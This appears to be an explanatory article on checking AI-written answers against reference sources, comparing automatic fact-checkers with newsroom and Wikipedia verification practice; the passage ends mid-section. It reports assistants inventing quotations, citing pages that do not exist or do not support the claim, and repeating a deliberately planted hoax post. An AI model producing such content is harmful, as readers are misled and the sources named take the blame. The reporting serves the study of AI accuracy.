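# Checking AI answers against reference sources: what newsroom verification rules teach

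## What a reference gate does and how newsrooms check facts

A reference gate is a step in an AI system that compares a drafted answer with reference documents to determine how much of the draft the reader sees. These documents can be an encyclopedia, a news archive, or web search results. Developers add such gates because language models write false statements as fluently as true ones, often in the same sentence, so readers can't tell them apart from the prose alone.

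News organisations have faced a version of this problem for much longer, because editors must decide whether to print what someone else wrote about events the editors never saw. Stack Overflow's *What can 500 years of journalism teach developers about AI trustworthiness?*, an article for programmers, argues that most newsroom safeguards "translate directly into engineering solutions". Some translate better than others because of how a gate works.

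### One answer, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the mixed martial artist Glover Teixeira, and it drafts four statements: he was born in Brazil; he became an American citizen on November 25, 2023; he has donated money to various charities; he is an inspiration to the whole sport. The draft is made up, but two of its statements come from biographies written by Perplexity, an AI search engine. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports the citizenship date from one biography and the charity line from another, about the actor Kang Ji-hwan.

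The gate first splits the draft into claims that it can check one at a time. Whole sentences are too large for this. In the 2023 data, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. How finely to split a sentence is a judgement call. The gate can keep the citizenship sentence whole or split it into a true claim (he became a citizen) and a false one (the date). Each claim also has to make sense on its own, so the gate replaces "he" with "Glover Teixeira". The remark about inspiration is an opinion that no document could settle, so a careful gate sets it aside.

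The system then retrieves a few passages from the reference for each claim. This works well when a passage directly addresses the claim. It works badly for the charity donations, because confirming that an article doesn't mention them requires the whole article, and the gate has only a few passages. When Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by one of their strongest automatic checkers, they traced 70% to retrieved passages that held no direct evidence for or against the claim.

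A language model then receives the claim, the passages and a question such as "True or False?" Its answer should depend only on the passages, but sometimes it doesn't. Wikipedia describes Samuel Oboh as a Canadian architect, yet a judge model with retrieval accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name.

Each claim gets a verdict. If the reference is Teixeira's Wikipedia article, it supports the claim about the birthplace, which means only that some passage states or implies it. The article contradicts the claimed citizenship date because it gives the date as November 2020. If the article doesn't mention charity, it does not settle the claim about donations.

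Designers decide separately what the gate does with a verdict. It can show the claim as drafted, attribute it ("according to Wikipedia"), change it, or withhold it. Two products could reach identical verdicts on this draft and still give readers quite different answers. The difference would be clearest for the donations, which one product might flag and the other drop.

### Three published checkers

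Researchers built the best-known checkers to grade language models. These tools split an answer into claims, search for evidence and check each claim against it, as a gate would, but they report a score instead of altering the answer. Anyone building a gate will probably reuse these methods and inherit their weaknesses.

FActScore appeared in May 2023. For an answer $y$ containing a set of facts $A_y$, and a reference $C$, the score is the share of the facts that the reference supports:

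$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The Teixeira draft, counted as four claims, would get 25%. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies and used Wikipedia as $C$, in practice only the article about each person. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a true claim that this restriction causes FActScore to mark wrong. A generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's article confirms this, but Flaherty's article does not, so FActScore counts an error.

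The original scores, now outdated, were 42% for InstructGPT, 58% for ChatGPT and 71% for Perplexity. Zhao and colleagues scored GPT-4o, itself now an old model, at 94.5% for biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% for those of about 500. Their checker searches the web when Wikipedia fails, which raises scores somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the difference.

SAFE, which Wei, Yang and colleagues published in March 2024, checks facts against Google search results instead of a single Wikipedia article. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), a language model splits the text into facts, rewrites each so that it stands alone, discards those irrelevant to the question, and runs up to five rounds of search on each of the rest before judging it. With this wider reference, the Hackford claim would pass. But SAFE is slow. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues count up to 13 calls to models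 and search engines for one claim in *EAVer* (2026), and Zhao and colleagues needed more than 28 minutes and about 49 cents per answer when they ran the steps one after another. Few readers would wait that long, so SAFE in its original form suits testing better than live use.

In *VERISCORE* (June 2024), Song, Kim and Iyyer objected that the two earlier tools treat everything in a text as checkable. SAFE, for example, had extracted "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better" as facts to verify. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place that identify it, and uses neighbouring sentences to work out whom a pronoun such as "he" refers to. It would exclude the opinion about Teixeira, which would raise the draft's share of supported claims from a quarter to a third with no change in its content.

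The difference between a contradicted claim and an inconclusive one matters more for a gate than for a score. When people compared 320 claims with search results for VeriScore, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Because so few were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into one label, "unsupported". SAFE's labels, which *DeepFact* (2026) lists as supported, not supported and irrelevant, don't separate the two groups either. A gate built on either set of labels would treat the wrong citizenship date and the undocumented donations alike, although it could correct the date and would have no grounds for calling the donations false.

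Tests rank the checkers differently. Zhao and colleagues compared verdicts on 786 claims with those of people who could use the whole internet, and found that FActScore agreed with the people 70% of the time and SAFE 84%. In September 2026, Zheng and colleagues ran each tool on the model GPT-4.1 and measured how many claims it passed among those that human annotators had marked unsupported. FActScore passed 47%, VeriScore 50% and SAFE 66%, excluding claims that a tool worded too differently from the annotators. The results probably differ partly because a checker that leans towards "supported" can agree with people about most sound claims and still pass the unsupported ones a gate is meant to stop. GPT-4.1 without search passed 61%, so SAFE's searches made it no stricter. Zheng and colleagues' own checker, which groups related claims and searches only when its confidence is low, still passed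 36%.

### Filtering, replacing and retrieving first

A filtering gate only removes or flags claims, so every claim left in the answer came from the model. Stack Overflow describes one version, called "assertion gating", in which the system compares each confident claim with retrieved passages and downgrades any that lack a close enough match. A replacing gate goes further and writes the reference's version into the answer.

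In the Teixeira draft, a filter deletes the citizenship date, while a replacing gate changes it to Wikipedia's date, November 2020. If Wikipedia were wrong and the model right, the filter would remove a true statement, and the replacing gate would also put a false one in its place. Replacement therefore requires a more reliable reference than filtering does, but it is more informative when the reference is correct.

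Correcting errors is also harder. Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT sentences with known errors and scored how closely the words it added matched those of a human editor. Working from memory on sentences it had written itself, ChatGPT scored 6.8 out of 100. Giving it three Wikipedia passages raised the score to 16.8, and adding human labels showing which facts were false raised it to 28.3. The model is long out of date, but the labels helped it about as much as the passages did.

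In practice, a model told to correct itself may filter out some claims and repair others. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, five 2026 models revised their summaries after rereading the source document. Human judges then preferred the human-written summary for faithfulness in 64% of comparisons, down from 68%. This improvement probably came more from filtering than from repair, since the study's likely explanation is that the models cut material they were unsure about, sometimes at the expense of coverage.

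A gate compares a draft with reference documents and produces a verdict, whereas retrieval before writing only gives the model documents to draft from. A system can do both, but in the 2023 tests Perplexity retrieved documents without checking its draft against them afterwards. It scored 71%, though copying the correct Wikipedia article would have scored 100%. In one case, it stated a critic's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman as fact. It attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to judge whether a sentence was supported.

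### How newsrooms check

Newsroom checking begins before drafting, with sourcing rules on what a reporter may state as fact. The Online News Association's ethics guide, *Accuracy*, recommends asking sources "How do you know that?", a question many reporters forget. Reporters should weigh a source's past reliability, consider whether the person was in a position to know, and tell readers how the source knows. They should not treat other people's unverified reporting as fact. Some organisations also want two sources for everything. These rules concern where a statement came from. FActScore has no equivalent, because it takes Wikipedia as given and tests whether statements match it.

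Some publications then pass the finished draft to a separate fact-checking desk. Cross (2025), in *We need fact-checkers more than ever. Here’s how to work with one*, recalls the routine from an internship at *SHAPE* magazine. Manuscripts arrived with every verifiable fact and quotation highlighted and numbered, and each number referred to a document or a person to phone. The checker read the person one fact at a time, without the original sentence ("Your hair is brown"), and crossed out each fact once the person confirmed it. This is almost the same as the claim-splitting step, but done by hand. Peter Canby, who oversaw the desk at *The New Yorker*, described the work to WNYC Studios as reporting in reverse. This checking finds many errors. Helfand (2025), in *Vaunted*, an article about that desk, admits to submitting the piece with 79 errors.

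Most published text never goes through this kind of check. Cross notes that reporters and copy desks do much of the checking at newspapers, and that book publishers employ no checkers. Poynter (2012) reported that *Newsweek* had dropped its checkers more than 15 years earlier, while *Time* still had a department. New checkers at *The New Yorker* learn not to trust books as references because books usually haven't been fact-checked, according to an extract in beSpacific's *The History of The New Yorker’s Vaunted Fact-Checking Department*.

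A good fact-checking desk also looks for what a story leaves out. In CJR's *The New Yorker's chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017), Canby's larger worry was an argument with "egregious missing ingredients". Checking each claim separately misses such omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a short generated biography of Mary I of England that scores well on precision but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

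Newsrooms also correct errors after publication. Chris Turpin, a radio news producer, told WNYC Studios that a fast-moving programme regularly gets things wrong and has to admit it, and that his did so almost daily. The Online News Association wants newsrooms to correct the archived copy as well, so that old errors aren't repeated in new stories. A gate that uses a news archive as its reference depends on newsrooms having made those corrections.

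Fact-checkers can phone people to verify a claim, which a reference gate usually can't do. CJR reports that two checkers called the 42 people mentioned in a *New Yorker* story about an Iraqi SWAT team in the battle for Mosul, and some asked them to call back later because they were in combat. Such calls can turn up evidence that was never written down, or show that the written record is wrong. A gate can check a claim only against existing text, so if nobody ever wrote about Teixeira's donations, it can't distinguish a true claim about them from an invented one.

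*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* shows how much the choice of reference documents can affect a checker's result. It ran four checkers, including FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore, on plain-language summaries of scientific papers, and gave them only each summary's source paper as reference. Summaries by human writers scored 0.689, below all five AI models, which ranged from 0.724 to 0.752. The human writers had added accurate background that was not in the paper, and the checkers marked it as unsupported. When the checkers could also search the web, the scores for the same human summaries recovered. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) cites earlier research that also found that verdicts depend on which source of facts the checker receives. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that this choice moved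 scores more than any training method they tried. So when a gate withholds or rewrites a claim, it may bring the answer closer to the reference without bringing it closer to the truth.

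## Being supported by a source and being true

A source supports a claim if it states or implies the claim. The claim is true if it matches the facts, whether or not anyone has written them down.

One page can even support two claims that can't both be true. Wikipedia's article on the Bob Marley Museum in Kingston gave both 1986 and 1987 as the year the museum was founded, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

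### The four cases

The museum opened on May 11, 1986, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported the opening the next day. An answer that gave this date and cited the *Gleaner* would be true and supported by its source. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary at the top of many search pages, gave the year as 1987.

A true claim can also lack support. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, gives an example. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Google's assistant Gemini whether Türkiye is in the EU, the reply included no source, on the grounds that the fact was widely known. Türkiye is not a member, so a plain "no" is true, but a reader who wanted to confirm it would have to look elsewhere.

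Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, deliberately created a source for a false claim. He published a blog post about a South Dakota hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and named himself the winner. A day later, Google ranked him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and cited his victory. An honest source can also support a false claim if it is out of date. In an answer about bird flu, Microsoft's Copilot said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006.

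Other claims are both false and unsupported. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's bin workers, Perplexity appears to have invented quotations from a trade union and the city council. BBC reviewers could not find the quotations in the cited articles.

| | The reference supports the claim | The reference does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | Museum opened in 1986: the gate shows it | Türkiye is outside the EU: false rejection |
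| False | Germain won the championship: false acceptance | Birmingham quotations: the gate stops them |

A gate checks only whether a source supports a claim, so it can't separate true claims from false ones. A gate that stopped every unsupported claim would have removed both the Birmingham quotations and the Türkiye answer, but it would have let through the claim about the hot-dog champion.

Within the right-hand column, a gate can do slightly better when the reference contradicts the claim. Google's overview said there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organisation's own list of inductees, which included him. The system had misread the list, and a gate that compared the answer with it could have corrected the error.

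Switching to another reference can change the column, as almost any encyclopedia would for the Türkiye claim, but not the row.

### How often AI Overviews are correct and supported

Oumi, an AI start-up, measured both whether Google's AI Overviews were true and whether their sources supported them, at the request of The New York Times. It ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google upgraded AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

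The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers, which OpenAI built to test language models. For each question, Oumi's software collected the overview and the passages it cited. Oumi then used GPT-5 to check whether the overview contained the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to check whether the cited passages supported each sentence. Oumi left out overviews whose cited passages it could not find, so its percentages cover only the rest.

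In the February round, 91% of overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The citations supported 67% of individual claims.

The gap looks larger than it is because the correctness test covered only the answer to the question asked, while the support test covered every claim in the overview. Suppose an overview gives the right opening year for the Marley museum and adds a sentence about its gift shop. If the cited pages mention the year but not the shop, the overview counts as correct but not fully supported, even though the pages support its main answer. An overview could also pass both tests while repeating a false detail from a bad web page, because nobody checked whether the extra details were true.

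Longer overviews also have more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each claim independently had a 67% chance of being supported, an overview with two claims would be fully supported 45% of the time, and one with five claims 14% of the time.

Between the two rounds, the share of correct overviews rose from 85% to 91%, as the Miami Herald reports, but the share of those correct overviews that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56%. From these figures, the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported appears to have fallen from about 54% to 40%, close to the 39% that Oumi reported. This may be because Gemini 3 relied more on its training or wrote longer overviews. Oumi calls the unsupported claims hallucinations, but some of them are probably true.

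If Google withheld every overview with an unsupported claim, it would remove 52 with the right answer out of every 100 overviews. The remaining ones would be more accurate only if wrong overviews were fully supported less often than right ones, and Oumi's post doesn't give the rate for the wrong ones. Accuracy would rise to 100% if none of the nine wrong overviews had full support, and fall to 81% if all nine did.

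Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers (a problem discussed in the next section) and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a smaller, fact-checked version that Google built. That is a fair reply to the first objection but doesn't address the second. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed, so the error rate is probably higher than for everyday searches. It adds that the study never tested whether ordinary search results would give people better answers.

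Errors in the answer key can't explain the 67%, because Oumi judged support without using the key. But Google's model may have used other parts of the cited pages, or sources it did not list, in which case HallOumi++ would have marked a well-founded claim as unsupported. Oumi checked HallOumi++ by hand on only 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and it invites readers to sign up in its account of the study. A finding that a third of claims lack support is good advertising for a tool that detects such claims. Outsiders could not easily repeat the measurement, since the company had not released HallOumi++ when it published the results.

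### How journalists rated news answers

The EBU and BBC used human raters instead of an AI judge. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions such as "Who is the Pope?" 271 journalists rated more than 3,000 responses without knowing which assistant had written them. The main percentages come from the 2,709 responses to a shared set of 30 questions.

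The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing links and sources that did not support the claim. They found significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead a reader, in 20%.

Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Yet all four had significant accuracy problems at similar rates, between 18% and 22%. An assistant's sourcing record was a poor guide to its accuracy in this comparison, but four assistants are too few to establish a general rule.

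Gemini's result may partly reflect the prompt. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and Gemini often named the broadcaster without linking to any of its articles. The broadcasters also have a stake in the findings, since they want AI companies to use their material on better terms and are pressing regulators to act. Project teams reviewed every significant issue the journalists reported, to guard against careless ratings.

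The BBC had run a smaller test about six months earlier. Comparing only its own ratings, it found that the share of responses with significant issues had fallen from 51% to 37%. Some of the drop could come from differences in the questions or in the product versions, as the earlier test used paid versions of some assistants.

The models in the 2025 study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, so its error rates are not a reliable guide to today's. The EBU wrote in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was seeking ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared by December 2026. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a separate series of chatbot tests with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

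### Wikipedia's "verifiability, not truth"

Wikipedia's editors had to deal with the difference between support and truth long before AI companies did. For years their policy read, "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth", a wording that The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth* quotes in a defence of the policy. Editors had to ask whether readers could check that a reliable source had already published the material, and could not rely on their own belief that it was true.

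The case for this rule is practical. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers who disagree about what happened usually can't settle the matter by investigating it, but they can often agree on what a book says. *Wikipedia's epistemological methods*, a 2008 History News Network post, notes that some people read the policy as a postmodern theory of truth and others as a concession to how Wikipedia works. The second reading makes more sense, because editors can believe there is a true answer and still doubt that an argument among strangers will find it.

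Critics objected that the rule kept out true statements. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse cited primary sources to correct what he considered a serious error in Wikipedia's article on the 1886 Haymarket affair. Other editors undid his changes within minutes, according to ArtsJournal's *Wikipedia, Truth, Verifiability And 'Undue Weight'*. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier struggled to correct his own entry from first-hand knowledge of his career.

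The rule could also let false statements in, because a published statement may be no better founded than an unpublished one. Slashdot's *Wikipedia's New Definition of Truth* quotes the technology writer Simson Garfinkel, who pointed out that many publications do no fact-checking and that many others just call the subject of an article and ask whether the writer got it right.

The slogan caused some of the trouble. In *verifiability rfc*, a 2011 discussion among editors, one supporter of new wording called it "a great slogan" but thought it confusing enough to need more explanation. Wikipedia no longer uses the slogan to define its threshold. *Verifiability, and truth*, a later essay by contributors, describes the slogan in the past tense and argues that content must also fit the known facts, although such essays do not bind other editors.

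Even the old policy was stricter than a gate that shows whatever its reference supports. Under its rule that verifiability "does not guarantee inclusion", a statement needed a published source, but editors could still leave it out for other reasons. When the gate's reference is Wikipedia, an error in a publication can pass into an article and then through the gate.

### Whether readers check

There is still an argument for requiring answers to be supported by a source, even though that support can't guarantee they are true. If an answer comes with its source, readers can check it, and if it is wrong, someone is answerable for the mistake.

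Readers can use a citation to check a claim only if they can open the cited page and find the evidence there. The EBU and BBC found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all produced links to pages that did not exist. Other links led to paywalled articles. The Swiss broadcaster SRF found that many of the figures in a ChatGPT answer about Chinese exports appeared in neither of its sources, which made them nearly impossible to verify. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called such references "ceremonial citations". A gate can prevent much of this by confirming that the cited page exists and contains a passage that supports the claim.

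A citation doesn't ensure that anyone reads the cited page. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, examined the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The records don't establish that the overviews caused this difference, although it persisted after the researchers controlled for query type and individual habits.

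The 1% figure may be slightly low because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier account of the same data, states that 88% of overviews cited three or more sources. Also, not every unclicked link is a failure to check, since many searches are about things that hardly need checking.

In a smaller study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students the sole task of judging the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. The students still clicked on few references. The rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, and they mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Twelve students can't represent the public, but people told to judge accuracy would probably check more than usual.

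People report much more checking in surveys than browsing records show. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026), Reeves describes an Ipsos study for a British publishers' association, which found that 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link in a response, as would 34% of people shown a Google search with an AI Overview. The association has an interest in low figures because its members lose money when readers don't click, but these figures are still far above the 1% in the browsing records.

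In a survey reported in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from chatbots to news sources. This figure is easy to misread because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Among those who did, the share was 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reported the 4% figure under the heading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources".

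The gap between 1% and 42% comes partly from what each study measured. The browsing records count visits across every kind of search, whereas the Reuters Institute relied on self-reports from people who deliberately use chatbots for news. People probably also overstate how often they check. The browsing records are the better guide to ordinary use, and they suggest that most readers accept or reject an answer without seeing its source.

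A few careful readers might be enough if their checking helped everyone else. On Wikipedia, one person's correction reaches every later visitor. But Google's system may generate a new overview for each search, even seconds apart, so a reader who spots an error in one may not help the next person who searches. Citations are more useful to researchers who test answers in bulk. Oumi could measure how often sources supported Google's answers only because Google displays those sources.

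It is also hard to say who is answerable for errors in AI answers. The Decoder reports that Google, in a legal dispute over false claims in AI Overviews, has argued that people can verify the sources themselves. That would shift much of the burden onto readers who rarely click through to the sources. Publishers may bear some of the burden too. In BBC research cited by the EBU and BBC, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

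In one such case, ChatGPT stated that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while his appeal was still under way. The BBC reviewer considered the mistake unfair to the police and serious enough to bring an editorial complaint. The BBC could not have fixed it by correcting its article, because the article was right. A gate that caught the mismatch would have protected both the police and the BBC.

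Checking the citation is least useful when the source itself is wrong. Anyone who followed Google's link about the hot-dog champion would have found Germain's blog post, which agreed with the answer. To discover the hoax, they would have needed a second source that did not depend on his post.

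## When a fallible reference makes answers more accurate

A hoax page is an extreme case, but ordinary references contain errors too. A gate that checks answers against an imperfect reference can still make them more accurate. Whether it does depends more on whether the AI model makes the same errors as the reference than on how many errors the reference contains.

### How often newspapers and Wikipedia err

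Most surveys of newspaper accuracy ask people in the stories to identify errors. Mitchell Charnley introduced this method in 1936, according to Stray's post on news accuracy. Charnley mailed clippings from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them, who found errors in 46% of the articles they returned. For the largest such survey, published in 2005, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon sent each of 4,800 articles from 14 US newspapers to a source cited in it. The sources returned 3,287 articles and reported errors in 61% of them.

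*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) gives the share of US articles with a factual error, such as a wrong name, date or quotation, as 48%. The 61% also includes articles whose facts were right but which the source considered misleading, most often because essential information was missing. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) wrongly reported that 61% of articles "contain factual inaccuracies". A gate that used this article as its reference would let an AI model make the same mistake.

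Sources can reliably check the spelling of their own names, but they aren't neutral about how a story portrays them. An American study from the late 1960s found that sources were less critical of reporters they knew. Another, from 1982, found that reporters often insisted their stories were accurate, and concluded that many supposed errors were differences of opinion. Researchers in Ireland avoided this problem in 2009 by checking 54 newspaper items themselves. They found at least one error in 29 of them, slightly more than half, which is close to the American figure.

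Porlezza and colleagues repeated Maier's survey in 2008 with five regional newspapers in Switzerland and five in Italy. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60% of 504 articles. Italian sources found them in 52%, but they returned only 154 of 1,000 questionnaires, so that result is only exploratory. The Swiss papers may not have been less accurate than the American ones. Swiss sources rated the errors as less serious and trusted their newspapers more, so they may have been reporting smaller mistakes.

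These percentages make newspapers look worse as references than they are, because a gate checks individual claims, not whole articles. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* reports that Maier's sources listed 2,615 factual errors, or about 0.8 per article. If a typical article contained 30 checkable claims, fewer than 3% of them would be wrong. Most of those errors probably stayed in the archives, since no newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles.

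The risk also varies with the kind of claim. American sources reported misquotations in 21% of articles and wrong numbers in 13%, but wrong dates in only 2.2%. Articles differ in how many quotations and dates they contain, so these aren't error rates for each kind of claim. Even so, a news archive is probably a better reference for when a council met than for what its leader said at the meeting.

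In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia as it stood on November 1, 2024. An AI tool called CLAIRE searched the rest of Wikipedia for statements that conflicted with each fact. It flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed that 23 of them, 3.3% of the sample, contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.0%.

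In one contradiction that the team collected separately, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936. Costa's article says he was born on February 27, 1902, which would make him 34 for most of that year. More than half of the 331 contradictions in this collection were numerical, and 23% of the total involved numbers that differed by one, like the two opening years for the Bob Marley Museum.

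The 3.3% is a lower bound on contradictions, because CLAIRE may have missed some. The share of Wikipedia statements that are false could be lower than 3.3%, because some conflicts come from differing definitions, and in others the false statement may be the one outside the sample. It could also be higher, because an error that no other article contradicts isn't counted.

Contradictions within a reference also mean that a gate could accept or reject the same claim, depending on which passage it retrieves. Researchers test fact-checking systems on FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims that its creators labelled by comparing them with Wikipedia. Semnani and colleagues found that other passages in Wikipedia contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. For example, one article dated the French title of Duke of Châtellerault to 1515, while a table elsewhere dated it 23 years earlier.

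### What a gate does to precision

Suppose that a share $a$ of the claims in a model's drafts is true, and that a filtering gate passes true claims at rate $s$ and false ones at rate $f$. Of all the claims drafted, a share $as$ is true and passes, and a share $(1-a)f$ is false and passes. The precision of what the reader sees is

$$P = \frac{as}{as + (1-a)f}$$

Without the gate, precision would be $a$. Setting $P > a$ and multiplying out gives $s > as + (1-a)f$, which simplifies to $s > f$ as long as the drafts contain both true and false claims. So a filtering gate makes answers more accurate whenever it passes true claims at a higher rate than false ones, even if it often misjudges both. The size of the improvement is easier to see in odds:

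$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

Passing the gate multiplies the odds that a claim is true by $s/f$. If a true claim is seven times as likely to pass as a false one, odds of 9 to 1 become 63 to 1.

The table applies this to 100 claims, of which 90 are true. In each case the gate passes 70% of the true claims, and only the share of false claims it passes changes.

| | True claims shown | False claims shown | Precision | True claims lost |
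|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 90 | 10 | 90.0% | 0 |
| Gate passes 10% of false claims | 63 | 1 | 98.4% | 27 |
| Gate passes 60% of false claims | 63 | 6 | 91.3% | 27 |
| Gate passes 80% of false claims | 63 | 8 | 88.7% | 27 |

A gate might pass 60% of false claims because the model has learned many of the reference's mistakes. It would still raise precision slightly, but it would block almost seven true claims for every false one, compared with three if it passed only 10% of false claims. If it passed 80%, it would make answers shorter and less accurate. That could happen on a subject where the reference omits many true facts but repeats popular myths.

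As models become more accurate, the same filter blocks more true claims for each false one it stops. If 99% of the drafted claims were true and the gate passed 70% of true claims and 10% of false ones, it would block 33 true claims for every false one. That could be acceptable for advice on drug doses, but few people would want it for a travel guide.

Even with an entirely correct reference, the gate can have a poor $s$ or $f$. It stops true claims that the reference doesn't mention, and it passes false ones when the judge model misreads a passage. In tests that Zheng and colleagues ran in September 2026, checkers passed 36% to 66% of the claims that human annotators had marked unsupported. Some of those claims may have been true, but the results suggest that 10% is optimistic for $f$ with present tools.

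*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures the same improvement, $P - a$, and calls it "verifier gain". In the study, AI models judged their own and one another's answers to logic puzzles, maths problems and knowledge tests. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked those of a model from another family. More generally, the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems also tended to accept more of their own wrong answers.

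The checkers in this study had no reference documents, and the models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, are now old. But the formula also applies to documents. Either kind of checker is most useful when it is wrong about different claims than the model it checks.

### Why a gate doesn't always pass on the reference's errors

A sceptic might argue that answers that pass a gate must contain the errors of its reference and can be no more accurate than that reference. Every reference contains errors, and a gate can't distinguish them from the true statements around them, so it passes any false claim that the reference supports.

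References do contain errors, as the surveys of newspapers and Wikipedia show, and a gate passes false claims that its reference supports, as it would have done with Germain's hot-dog championship. But the conclusion doesn't follow for a filtering gate, because it adds nothing to the draft. An error in the reference can reach the reader only if the model has written the same error.

If only the reference is wrong, a filter can at worst remove a true claim, which lowers $s$. The error has no effect if the model never mentions the subject.

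Errors that a model invents rarely match errors in a reference. A gate would pass the wrong citizenship date in the Teixeira draft only if Wikipedia gave the same wrong date. Suppose Wikipedia gave the wrong year for 4% of such events, and was equally likely to give any of 20 wrong years. It would then match an invented year about once in 500 cases. Checking against a reference with many errors can therefore still catch nearly all inventions of this kind, if the reference covers the subject and the judge reads it correctly.

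The sceptic's argument is much stronger when the model and the reference share an error. There are many opportunities for this, because developers train models on encyclopedias and news archives. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that training texts often contain many factual errors, which models can replicate, although later training reduces some common misconceptions. If a model learned from Wikipedia that the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, a gate that retrieved the same sentence would pass the claim.

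Models seem to learn consistent errors more readily than scattered ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes small models trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. When the incorrect solutions varied at random, the models favoured the correct solution in 74.5% of test pairs. When the incorrect solutions all followed one false rule, this fell to 47.2%. When the false rule supplied 60% of the training solutions, the models preferred it in 72% of pairs. Commercial models are far larger and learn from much more varied text, so the percentages won't carry over. The pattern is still plausible, since a myth that many pages repeat in the same form is easier to learn than a typing error on one of them.

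Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a possible case of shared error while looking for wrong answers in the keys to AI tests. They examined several reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers. On questions where the key seemed to be wrong, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with it 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it to do well on them, but it's impossible to tell which from its answers alone. Checking this model against the key would make it look accurate on questions where it was wrong.

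The design of some systems makes the answer and the reference share errors. If a model writes its answer from retrieved pages and a gate then compares the answer with the same pages, the gate can catch a misreading but will pass any error the model copied faithfully. Google's answer about the hot-dog championship contained an error of this kind.

### Replacing the model's answer

A replacing gate can introduce the reference's errors, so the accuracy of both the model and the reference matters. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 claims on subjects that the reference covers, the model is right on 99% and the reference on 96%, and their errors are independent.

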